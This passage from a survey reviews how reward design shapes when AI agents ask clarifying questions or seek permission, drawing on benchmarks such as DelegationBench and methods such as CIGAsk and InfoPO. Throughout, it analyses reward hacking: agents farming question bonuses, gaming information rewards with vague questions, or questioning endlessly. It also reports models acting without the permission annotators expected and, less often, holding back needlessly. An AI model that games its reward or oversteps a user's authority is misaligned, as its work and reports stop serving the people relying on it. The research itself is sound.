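They also tested whether an agent adjusts to the value of the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the executive, the gain in its average score for partial progress fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. It asked most often about outcome-critical versions with the supervisor (0.99 times per run) and least often about benign versions with the executive (0.22). How often it asked therefore depended, at least roughly, on both the need for an answer and the value of the user's time.

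The three labels depend on the agents that produced them. If every agent assumes the customer means the first jacket in the catalogue and happens to be right, the task is labelled benign even though nobody could have known the answer. A person reviewing the same task might well prefer that the agent ask.

#### Permission as well as information

An agent can have a reason to ask for permission even when it knows every fact it needs. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models seek approval before they act on a user's behalf. Each of the 156 scenarios describes an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder, and the agent is about to move a file to the Trash in one scenario and delete it permanently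 in the other.

Three annotators labelled the scenarios, and the majority favoured acting in 69 of the 149 cases where there was a majority, so Pochampally can count both unwarranted actions and needless stops. Across ten models, the share of cases in which a model acted when the majority would have stopped ranged from 20.2 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 58.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 54.8 per cent. The share in which a model held back when the majority would have acted varied much less, from 19.4 to 29.0 per cent. Most models therefore acted too readily more often than they held back needlessly.

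An agent can often agree with people without judging well when to ask. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that asks for permission whenever certain risky words appear. It agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but changed its decision in only 9 of 48 matched pairs. The models changed theirs in the intended direction in 46 to 71 per cent of pairs. The annotators split two to one on 70 of the 149 majority decisions. Only eight of the 149 called for a missing fact, so the test covers requests for permission far better than the requests for missing information in HiL-Bench.

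DelegationBench also gives a reason to watch agents work instead of asking them what they would do. When Pochampally gave the models tools and had them carry out 48 of the tasks, every model stopped to ask less often than it did when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. In a separate check, three of the models almost perfectly followed explicit written rules about when to ask, so a general inability to follow rules doesn't explain the difference.

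## Redesigning the reward for questions

If an agent asks too few questions, its designers can change the reward used to train it. They can move some of the reward to earlier turns, reduce the penalty for questions, reward good questions or the information they bring out, or penalize silence as well as speech. Moving reward to earlier turns can leave the best policy unchanged. The other changes alter which policy gets the most reward, so each can also create a loophole.

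### Moving reward to earlier turns

A question usually lowers the reward at once, while its benefit arrives only with the final answer. Designers could add a bonus as soon as the agent asks or learns something, but then the agent may do best by collecting bonuses. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus at each step:

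bonus = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. In a dialogue, the situation is the conversation so far plus the hidden task variable. The potential might be the probability that some fixed model assigns to the right answer.

Without discounting, the bonuses in a conversation of three turns add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

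The intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses are added up. If the designers set the potential to zero once the conversation is over, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on how the conversation began. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation works with discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some task.

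Setting the potential to zero at the end of the dialogue matters. Suppose a customer is equally likely to mean either of two jackets, with the usual rewards of +1 and −1 and a penalty of 0.1 per question. The designers set the potential to 0.3 times the number of questions asked so far. The assistant asks which jacket the customer means, then asks whether the customer needs anything else, and then gives the right size.

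| Turn | Original reward | Shaped, potential zero at the end | Shaped, potential left at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which jacket | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Asks if the customer needs anything else | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gives the right size | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Skipping the empty second question earns 0.9 under both the original reward and correct shaping, so the assistant should skip it. If the potential doesn't return to zero, skipping it earns 1.2 and asking it earns 1.4. Each further question adds another 0.2, so the assistant does best by delaying its answer as long as it can.

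Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, even when the reward function makes a bad policy optimal. If the reward function gives +1 for any size, regardless of which jacket the customer meant, guessing gets 1 and asking gets 0.9, and no choice of potential will reverse that order. Shaping can only help when the reward already favours asking but the agent has not learned to ask.

Even then, whether shaping helps depends on the training method. In GRPO with one total reward per attempt, all the attempts at a task start from the same situation, so shaping shifts their totals equally and leaves every advantage unchanged. It therefore would not help the agent described earlier, which is penalized for questions before it can use the replies. With methods that estimate values turn by turn, such as Q-learning, the agent gets a higher reward immediately after a question, so it may keep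 asking long enough to learn how to use the answers.

Many bonuses that researchers describe as shaping don't have this form. For example, Trinh and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.3 for each successful question and did not subtract it at the end.

### Making questions cheaper

If the penalty for asking is what makes silence pay, the simplest repair is to lower it. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* makes questions free up to a budget. A user in a simulated home says, "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but there are several cups. The robot has to find them and identify the right one by asking yes/no questions about appearance, location or size. Before training, a language model with full knowledge of the home lists the steps of each task and every sequence of questions that would settle which object the user wants. The robot then earns:

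- +10 for completing the task
- +2.5 for each intermediate step, such as picking up the right cup
- up to +1 in total for useful questions, shared equally among the number the task needs
- −0.05 for each question beyond the budget
- −0.01 for each step.

With a shared total, the robot can't collect more reward by continuing to ask questions. In a task that needs three, the first three useful questions earn 0.33 each and later ones earn nothing.

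The next table compares this reward with simpler ones. "New tasks" are combinations of ambiguities that the robot never encountered in training, and many of them need more questions.

| Training | Success, new homes | Questions ÷ minimum needed | Success, new tasks | Questions ÷ minimum needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for intermediate steps | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
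| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| Full reward, robot can't ask | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |
| No training, program picks an object at random | 37.3% | – | 23.7% | – |

The robot in the first row never asked a question, but it isn't a clear example of a silent policy. Picking a cup at random would have succeeded more than a third of the time, so this robot hadn't learned the task at all. The robot in the second row asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed and still did no better than random choice, so its questions were effectively useless.

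The budget in the full reward was the minimum number of questions each task needed, but the robot asked 2.6 times that number because the penalty for extra questions was small. Each question beyond the budget reduced the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the step it took, while success added 10. An extra question therefore increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. When the researchers raised the budget by one, two or four questions, both the success rate and the number of questions rose.

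A free budget removes the agent's reason to stay silent. With one free question in the jacket shop, always asking earns 1 on every request, so it beats never asking however rare ambiguous requests are. But an unnecessary question about a clear request no longer reduces the reward, so training won't discourage it. The robot's designers could match the budget to each task because they had built the tasks and knew how many questions each needed, but that number isn't given for a real customer's request.

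#### Charging only for wrong questions

*CAVEN* (Liu, Paul and colleagues, 2023) made the penalty depend on the answer. A simulated robot must find the source of a sound that may stop before the robot arrives. It can continue alone, ask a helper for directions, or propose a route and ask whether it is right. The helper answers a proposed route with "yes", or with "no" followed by directions.

Once the robot has used up its allowance of requests for directions, the penalty rises with each request. The penalty for the k-th request is 0.6 − e⁻ᵏ, which is 0.46 for the second and 0.55 for the third, and approaches 0.6. Proposing a wrong route incurs the same kind of penalty, while proposing a correct one incurs only a fraction δ of it. The robot also receives a penalty for asking again too soon.

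| Share of the penalty for a correct question (δ) | Success with unfamiliar sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% |
| 0 | 42.0% |

An earlier robot that could only request directions succeeded 26.2 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues think that the larger gap between the penalties for right and wrong questions gave the robot a stronger incentive to predict good routes. But lowering δ also reduces the overall penalty for asking, and the robot may have done better because it asked more. The comparison doesn't include the number of questions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

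The scheme has an odd effect in the jacket shop. Suppose the assistant thinks the customer means the black jacket with probability p, and asks, "Do you mean the black one?" It loses c only if the customer says no. Since either reply reveals the right jacket, asking earns 1 − c × (1 − p) on average, and guessing earns 2p − 1. The difference is

(2 − c) × (1 − p)

This is positive for every p below 1, provided c is below 2. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure should therefore still ask, because the expected penalty shrinks as fast as the benefit. With a flat penalty of 0.1, it should stop asking at 95 per cent. Penalising only wrong questions rules out silence, but it rewards confirmations that a customer would find pointless. In *CAVEN*, only the penalty for asking too often discourages them.

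The robot doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole much. Only about 40 per cent of its proposed routes were right. It tended to propose routes when it was moderately confident and to ask for directions when its confidence was low.

### Paying for questions and for information

Cheaper questions don't help an agent that never learns what to ask. Designers can pay for good questions directly, as Acikgoz and colleagues do with their booking agent:

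reward = format + quality of the question

The format part is 1 if the agent writes its reasoning and its question between the correct markers, with partial credit if one is missing. A language model judges the quality. The agent gets no reward for completing a booking, yet its success rate on a standard set of booking tasks rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent, just above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1 per cent. Better questions evidently led to more bookings.

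The formula rewards a question whether or not the agent needs to ask one. A reply without a question loses the judge's score and part of the format score, and nothing penalises asking too much, so the policy with the highest reward is to ask a well-worded question every time. Conversations didn't get longer after training, which suggests that the agent didn't fully adopt this policy. The judge also scores each question before the user replies, so it can reward one that sounds helpful but draws no useful information from the user.

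#### Information about the right answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* waits for the reply. Its method, CIGAsk, shows the conversation to a frozen copy of the model twice, once with the user's reply and once without it, and compares the probabilities that the copy gives to the right answer:

information gain = ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

The method limits this figure to between −0.5 and 2, and the reward for the question is 0.3 times the result. If the reply "the black one" raises the probability of the right size from 50 per cent to nearly 100, the gain is about 0.69 and the reward is about 0.21. If the assistant asks whether the customer needs anything else and the customer says "no", the gain is close to zero. The reward is negative if a reply lowers the copy's probability of the right answer.

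Rewarding information gain can change the best policy, because it isn't potential-based shaping. It looks like a difference in potential, with log probability as the potential, but the agent keeps the reward at the end.

An attempt without questions earns no information reward of either sign, so CIGAsk adds a second reward that depends on whether human annotators called the request ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
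|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Staying silent on an ambiguous request now incurs a penalty. The reward also encourages asking because correct silence, meaning silence on a clear request, earns zero. If the agent thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for silence, so asking is better once p exceeds one third. If correct silence also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

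The main test uses questions about company accounts. In one, the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and the company's table gives figures for two years. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the year the user means, with instructions never to state a figure, to reveal only the one detail the agent asked about, and to push back on vague questions. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations and then trained with a version of GRPO. In the results table, F1 measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the right one.

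| Agent | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Told to ask first, then answer | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses whether to ask, no training | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| After copying examples | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, reward for the answer only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| GRPO, with information gain | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| GRPO, with the ambiguity reward | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
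| GRPO, with both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The agent trained only to imitate examples asked no questions in the test, although the examples contained clarifying questions. During GRPO it sampled its words at random, which presumably produced enough questions for the rewards to act on. Most of the increase in questions came from the ambiguity reward. Rewarding information gain alone nearly doubled the rate of asking about ambiguous requests, but from a very low base.

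The best agent asks too many questions. About 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, roughly three in five of the agent's questions concerned requests that were already clear. A different model trained with the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B, was more selective, asking questions in response to 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and 3.1 per cent of clear ones.

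Each result comes from a single training run, and one comparison suggests that runs vary a good deal. Changing the ambiguity reward from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 to about 70, below the 73.6 reached without that reward. A reward of 0.1 shouldn't do worse than none, so the contributions of the two rewards, five or six points each, are uncertain. The rise from never asking to asking about most ambiguous requests is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, and it recurred with two other models.

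#### Who does the scoring, and who answers

When the agent in training scored its own questions, instead of the frozen copy, F1 fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the agent asked about only 23.3 per cent of ambiguous requests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* attributes the drop to a reward that shifts whenever the policy changes. Because the gain is a difference between two probabilities, an agent that scores itself could also raise it by becoming worse at answering without the reply.

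CIGAsk also limits a loophole in which an agent builds up reward by asking more questions. When it calculates advantages, it subtracts the average information reward of all the questions in a group of attempts from each question's reward, so a question gains only if it is more informative than average.

The method still depends on how accurately the simulated user answers. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent asked about only 46.2 per cent of ambiguous requests and F1 fell to 67.7. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand and found that the 7-billion model's replies matched the user's intent in all eight, while the 3-billion model's did so in one. When the agent asked which expense the user meant, the 3-billion model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Wrong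 replies like this make the right answer less likely, so the reward penalizes good questions and the agent learns to ask fewer of them.

The over-asking didn't extend to ordinary trivia. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the agent asked for clarification 5.6 and 9.4 per cent of the time and answered about as well as the original model.

#### Changes in the agent's next action

CIGAsk needs a right answer on file and a label for every request. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, measure information without either. After the user replies, the agent takes its next action, which may be another message or a command to a program. The training program then calculates how probable that action was given the reply, and how probable it would have been if the reply had read "No information found." The reward for the earlier turn is

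reward = average over the tokens of the next action of [ln π(token, with the reply) − ln π(token, without it)]

where π is the policy's own probability. If the agent would have done the same thing anyway, the reward is about zero. This resembles the positive listening that Eccles and colleagues added to their agents, except that the credit goes to the turn that brought out the reply.

Kong and colleagues use this reward mainly where the outcome reward gives no guidance. Early in training, between 31 and 42 per cent of groups in two of their benchmarks, and over three quarters in the third, contained attempts that all earned the same outcome. InfoPO combines the two signals through a gate, g:

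advantage = outcome advantage + β × g × information advantage

g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and β and T are settings. When every attempt earns the same outcome reward, the outcome advantage is zero, g is 0.5, and only information drives learning. As the outcomes spread out, g falls towards zero by an amount that depends on T. With a standard deviation of 0.5, g is 0.27 at the value of T used for two of the benchmarks, but practically zero at the value used for the third, a test of customer service.

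A theorem in the paper says that an agent can't succeed without information. If the user wants one of M equally likely things and the agent succeeds with probability 1 − δ, its expected total information reward must be at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ × ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). With 20 jackets and a success rate of 95 per cent, the minimum is about 2.65. For a silent agent, the total is zero, and the formula then allows a success rate of only 5 per cent, the same ceiling on guessing as before.

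The theorem concerns an idealised version of the reward, which compares the action's probability with its average over all possible replies. The training program uses a fixed placeholder instead of that average and averages over tokens, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. The theorem also shows only that success requires information, so an agent can collect plenty of information and still fail.

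#### What the information reward added

Results for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, support this. UserRL, RAGEN and Search-R1 are other reinforcement learning methods for multi-turn conversations.

| Method | Programs passing all tests | Travel planning | Retail support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.3% | 27.7% | 22.5% |
| UserRL | 34.2% | 53.8% | 16.3% |
| RAGEN | 36.1% | 47.7% | 23.1% |
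| Search-R1 | 35.5% | 48.2% | 23.4% |
| InfoPO | 43.9% | 58.9% | 24.4% |
| InfoPO without the gate | 37.2% | 54.8% | 19.8% |
| Information reward only | 28.5% | 35.2% | 15.2% |

InfoPO did best on all three tasks, though in retail support it beat the untrained model by only 1.9 points. When the agent was rewarded only for gathering information, not for completing the task, its retail performance fell below the untrained model's.

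The headline gain of 14 to 16 per cent over other GRPO-based methods is harder to interpret because it comes from averaging success rates with a game score that reaches almost 1.9. That game therefore counts for far more than any other task.

Agents trained with UserRL took fewer turns and wrote shorter messages from the start, and Kong and colleagues describe them as often committing to an action without enough information. On the same tasks, InfoPO agents took more turns early in training and fewer later on. By the end, most of their information reward came from the first few turns, so they had learned to clarify first and then act. In customer service, where conversations were already long and repetitive before training, the number of turns fell from the beginning.

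#### Can vague questions farm the reward?

An open question such as "Could you tell me more?" might draw a long reply that greatly changes the agent's next action without supplying what the task needs. Kong and colleagues tested for this by sorting questions into targeted ones, which asked for a specific item such as an order number, and generic ones, which did not. They then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

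| | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top tenth | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions earned more reward than generic ones, even when the replies compared were of similar length. Without it, generic questions earned slightly more and conversations grew longer. So the loophole exists, and the gate appears to close most of it.

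Some doubt remains because, even with the gate, a generic question earned more than half as much as a targeted one. The shares in the top tenth also depend on how often the agent asked each kind of question overall, which the paper doesn't report.

The check can't detect every way to exploit the reward, because InfoPO rewards any change in the next action, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the right answer. Suppose an assistant asks for an order number that it doesn't need and then reads it back to the customer. The customer's reply raises the probability of those digits from very low to very high, so the question earns a high reward. CIGAsk wouldn't reward the question, because the number doesn't make the right answer more likely.

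In a separate check, turns that the researchers judged useful earned 0.38 on average and meaningless ones 0.02, so such cases can't have been typical. But the researchers counted any message to the user as useful unless it was empty or repeated, so reading back a number would qualify.

InfoPO scores questions with the policy being trained. Doing this caused serious damage in the CIGAsk experiment, but InfoPO still improved on the alternatives. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the CIGAsk experiment used CIGAsk's own formula rather than InfoPO's. InfoPO also gives the information reward less weight as outcomes become informative, which may limit the harm from a score that shifts during training. Its extra calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long.

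An information reward can also be too weak to do anything, like the repair bonuses that Bao and colleagues tried without success.

### Charging for speech and silence together

Penalising an agent's questions can make it fall silent, while rewarding them can make it talk too much. One way to balance these risks is to use a single formula that penalises both needless speech and missed opportunities to speak. *SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) does this for assistants that watch a video as it plays and speak up when something relevant to the user's request happens. These assistants make statements instead of asking questions, but they also have to decide at every turn whether to speak.

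Liang and colleagues began with MMDuet2, an earlier assistant that learned when to speak by reinforcement learning. On one set of videos, it made 6,961 replies to 1,723 events. They trace this to its reward.

The largest part of MMDuet2's reward depends on how good the assistant's answer is throughout each event. A language model scores every reply from 0 to 4, and each score stands until the next reply. Silence counts as 0.5. A further reply changes this part of the reward in proportion to

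new score − current score

Trying another reply loses no reward if the score stays the same, and gains reward if the score rises, so the paper describes extra attempts as having almost no penalty. The formula does reduce the reward for a worse reply, so repetition is safest when the assistant's current score is low.

The reward does penalise replies outside any event, but only very slightly. If a video has N events and M turns outside them, a perfect answer to one event adds 2.625 ÷ N and a false alarm subtracts 0.5 ÷ M. With one event and 50 other turns, the assistant gains 2.625 for a perfect answer and loses 0.01 for a false alarm, so speaking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above about 0.4 per cent. The reward favours speaking all the time more strongly when events are rarer.

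#### A reward that counts replies

The new reward matches each event with at most one reply and gives that reply a credit between 0 and 1 for its content and timing. In its simplest form, it is

reward = 2 × total credit ÷ (number of replies + number of events)

Every reply increases the denominator, so needless replies lower the reward. An event that the assistant misses stays in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. The reward has the same form as Ask-F1, with events in place of blockers, and it gives the same threshold. Another reply is worth making if its expected credit is more than half the current reward.

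Two settings adjust the balance. One, γ, multiplies the number of unmatched replies, and the other, β, gives more weight to covering every event.

The formula does not penalize false alarms when the total credit is zero, so an assistant that has announced nothing correctly gets zero reward however many it makes. The problem is worse for a video without any relevant event, because the reward is zero for any number of replies and undefined for silence. Designers who want an assistant to learn when to say nothing at all would have to add a separate rule for such cases.

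#### Fewer replies in one place, more in another

Liang and colleagues trained two assistants on MMDuet2's data, one with β = 1.5 and the other with γ = 1.5. They tested both on OmniPro, the videos where MMDuet2 had replied too often, and on another collection, two parts of which are labeled EGO and WEB here. F1 measures how well the replies match the events in time.

| Assistant | OmniPro: replies per event | F1 | EGO: replies per event | F1 | WEB: replies per event | F1 |
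|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDuet2 | 4.04 | 25.9 | 0.54 | 24.8 | 1.25 | 71.8 |
| More weight on coverage (β) | 1.63 | 39.6 | 1.72 | 41.8 | 0.75 | 68.0 |
| Higher charge for false alarms (γ) | 0.71 | 34.6 | 0.79 | 41.9 | 0.38 | 49.5 |

On OmniPro, both new assistants spoke far less than MMDuet2 and timed their replies better, but they caught fewer events. MMDuet2 caught 65.2 per cent of them, the β version 52.1 per cent and the γ version 29.5 per cent.

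On EGO, MMDuet2 had said nothing in 39.6 per cent of the videos. The same new rewards made the assistants speak more here, and F1 rose by about 17 points. A flat penalty per reply could not have done this, because it only pushes towards silence.

The method fails on WEB, where events cover 81 per cent of the running time. A reply at a random moment will probably fall within an event, so holding back only loses chances to be right. Both new assistants did worse on WEB than MMDuet2, the γ version by 22 points.

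MMDuet2's long silences on EGO also weaken the explanation that it speaks too much elsewhere because its reward barely penalizes speaking. Such a reward should have made it speak too much on every kind of video, so something else, such as the data or the starting model, must have kept it quiet on EGO. The comparison can't isolate the reward's effect either. MMDuet2's designers hadn't released the model from which their reinforcement learning began, so Liang and colleagues built their own version, and the table compares the assistant trained from it with the finished MMDuet2. Training a third assistant from the rebuilt model with the old reward would have shown how much of the difference came from the reward.

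The same kind of formula could train a dialogue agent to ask questions, with necessary questions in place of events. Its designers would need a record of which questions each conversation required, as in HiL-Bench, and would have to choose γ and β. Liang and colleagues chose these values by hand and suggest deriving them from how much harm errors cause in actual use. In the jacket shop, that means deciding how many needless questions customers would tolerate to avoid being told one wrong size.

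## Why objectives for conversation are hard to specify

People want several things from a conversation, and designers can measure only some of them. A chess program, by contrast, can train on wins and losses because its designers only want it to win. The designer of a shopping assistant has to choose how many needless questions it may ask to avoid one order in the wrong size, even though customers would disagree about the number.

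### Several aims in one number

In 1997, Marilyn Walker and colleagues published PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. It takes the weights for different aims from users instead of designers. People complete tasks with a system and then rate their satisfaction. A regression, which fits a formula to data, estimates how strongly the ratings depend on task success and on costs such as the number of turns:

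performance = α × N(task success) − Σ wᵢ × N(costᵢ)

N puts every measure on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The regression supplies the weights α and wᵢ, and designers can use the result as a reward.

The regression weights can mislead because they are fitted to the conversations that people happened to have. Suppose no customer minds being asked questions, but customers with vague requests are harder to please. They give 7 out of 10 even when they get the right size, while customers with clear requests give 9. If the assistant asks one question about every vague request and none about the others, the regression will attribute the 2-point difference to the questions. An agent trained on that formula would ask too few questions.

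*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. The researchers had to choose a reward for it. Its speech recogniser often got callers' words wrong. The system could ask callers to confirm what they had said ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or carry on, and it could ask open or narrow questions. These choices allowed 2⁴² policies. The researchers had the system pick at random among sensible options in conversations with people, used the records to estimate how users respond, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

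One group of researchers chose task completion as the reward, and the policy they calculated completed more tasks. But they point out that the right time to confirm may depend on how designers measure success. Some users like frequent confirmations, even unnecessary ones, because they show that the system has understood. A reward for task completion does not measure that reassurance.

#### Three rewards for one robot

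Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared rewards directly. They put a small talking robot beside the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and in concise or detailed sentences, which made six settings. A learning program chose one for each visitor and gradually favoured the settings that succeeded more often. Success meant one of three things:

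- the visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7
- the conversation ended with thanks or a farewell
- the visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

The program learned separately from about 480 conversations for each reward. The researchers also ran the robot with randomly chosen settings. The table gives the success rates.

| Speech | High rating: learning | Random | Farewell: learning | Random | Two turns: learning | Random |
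|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% | 41.9% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 59.6% | 40.5% |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% | 40.3% | 0% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% | 62.8% | 39.2% | 24.4% | 55.6% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 43.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% | 73.7% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% | 71.6% | 0% | 47.3% | 59.8% | 75.7% |

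The robot learned to use mostly normal, detailed speech when success was measured by ratings, normal, concise speech when it was measured by farewells, and slow, concise speech when it was measured by turns. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which policy the robot learns.

In the random trials, fast speech did best on all three measures, which makes this less certain. Song and colleagues consider the two sets of data hard to compare, since they collected the random data mainly on holidays and most of the rest on weekdays. But the three learning runs also involved different visitors, which may explain some of the differences between those runs. The random trials seem to apply all three measures to the same 450 conversations, which makes them a fairer comparison of the rewards. Even there, some settings ranked differently depending on the measure. Normal,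 concise speech came third of six for ratings and last for farewells.

Song and colleagues advise operators to pick the reward that fits their goal. That works if the operator has one main goal, though each of these measures could distort how often an agent asks questions. Rewarding an assistant for getting a second turn encourages needless questions, while rewarding it for ending the conversation quickly encourages it to guess. A setting that works well on average may also suit some people badly. Solo visitors gave lower ratings than groups did, and normal, detailed speech worked comparatively well for solo visitors.

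### Success without a shared language

Even a single clear aim, such as naming the right object, leaves open how the agent should talk. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes two programs trained together on a guessing game. A-bot sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four shapes, four colours and four styles. Q-bot can't see the object but has a task, such as finding out its colour and shape.

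In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot replies with one. The symbols have no meaning at the start. After the second round, Q-bot outputs the two values, and both programs receive a reward of +1 if both values are correct and −10 otherwise. Since A-bot isn't given the task and Q-bot isn't shown the object, the designers expected a real exchange of questions and answers.

The programs trained with REINFORCE on 80 per cent of the objects. Kottur and colleagues then tested them on the rest.

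| Symbols for Q-bot | Symbols for A-bot | A-bot remembers the first round | Correct, training objects | Correct, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored Q-bot's questions. It sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, and Q-bot picked out the two values it needed. The questions were therefore meaningless, but the two bots still earned the full reward. This code failed on new objects because the bots had never learned symbol pairs for them.

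A-bot had twelve symbols, enough to give each of the four shapes, four colours and four styles its own, but the programs again developed a private code. Q-bot conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and its second had no consistent meaning. A-bot's two replies could be understood only as a pair.

In the last version, A-bot had 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of replies, exactly enough for the 16 combinations of two values. It had no memory, so it couldn't tell the first round from the second, and each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. Q-bot now used one symbol to ask for the shape, one for the colour and one for the style. When it asked for the colour, the reply "1" always meant blue. In most of the remaining errors, Q-bot asked the right question and A-bot gave a wrong answer.

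Agents built on language models are less free to invent a code, because they start with human language and GRPO penalises them for drifting too far from a reference model. A simulated user that doesn't learn can't develop a code with the agent either, which is one advantage of freezing the answering network, as Strub and colleagues did. An agent can still adapt to the oddities of a fixed simulator. One learned to ask vague questions because its simulated user answered them generously.

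### Asking is a means

Customers don't want an agent to ask questions for their own sake. If designers try to control how the agent talks by rewarding good questions, they treat a means as an end, which can produce very poor results.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has three situations. An agent first waits for an opportunity, which takes 15 steps on average in the version worked out here. It then enters an intermediate situation, where it loses 1 point and can either stay or move on to a goal worth 20 points. After reaching the goal, it has to wait again.

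A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the intermediate situation forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The intermediate situation has a low reward but a high *value*, meaning that an agent there can expect more reward in future than one that is still waiting. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates the two if it amounts to a mixture:

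mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the share of value in the mixture. With a share of 15 per cent, the numbers are:

| Situation | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

Under the mixed reward, a full cycle earns (1.66 + 19.83) ÷ 17, or about 1.26 per step. Staying in the intermediate situation earns 1.66 per step, so the agent earns the most by never going on to the goal. The best policy here changes once β exceeds about 13 per cent. If the goal were worth 1,000 points and the wait lasted 100 steps, about 1 per cent would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy once the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

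#### A bonus for asking

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise when an agent can't often repeat the rewarding event but can easily repeat a step that leads to it. A shop assistant is in this position because customers leave once they have the right size, but until then the assistant can always ask them another question.

Suppose an assistant earns 1 for giving a customer the right size and loses 0.1 for each question, and a new customer arrives an average of 15 turns after the last one is served. An assistant that asks one question and then answers correctly earns 0.9 every 17 turns, or 0.053 per turn. If the designers add a bonus of 0.2 for each question, that assistant earns 1.1 every 17 turns, or 0.065 per turn, but one that asks the same customer questions forever earns 0.1 per turn. Any bonus above about 0.16 makes endless questioning earn more than serving customers.

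Most training treats each conversation as a separate episode, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the next customer. Any bonus above the 0.1 penalty for asking a question is then too high, unless the designers cap the total bonus.

Rewarding a means as if it were the end can also teach an agent to stay silent. For example, a penalty per turn is meant to encourage quick help, but it can make ending the conversation without helping the best policy.

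#### Learning the mistake from people

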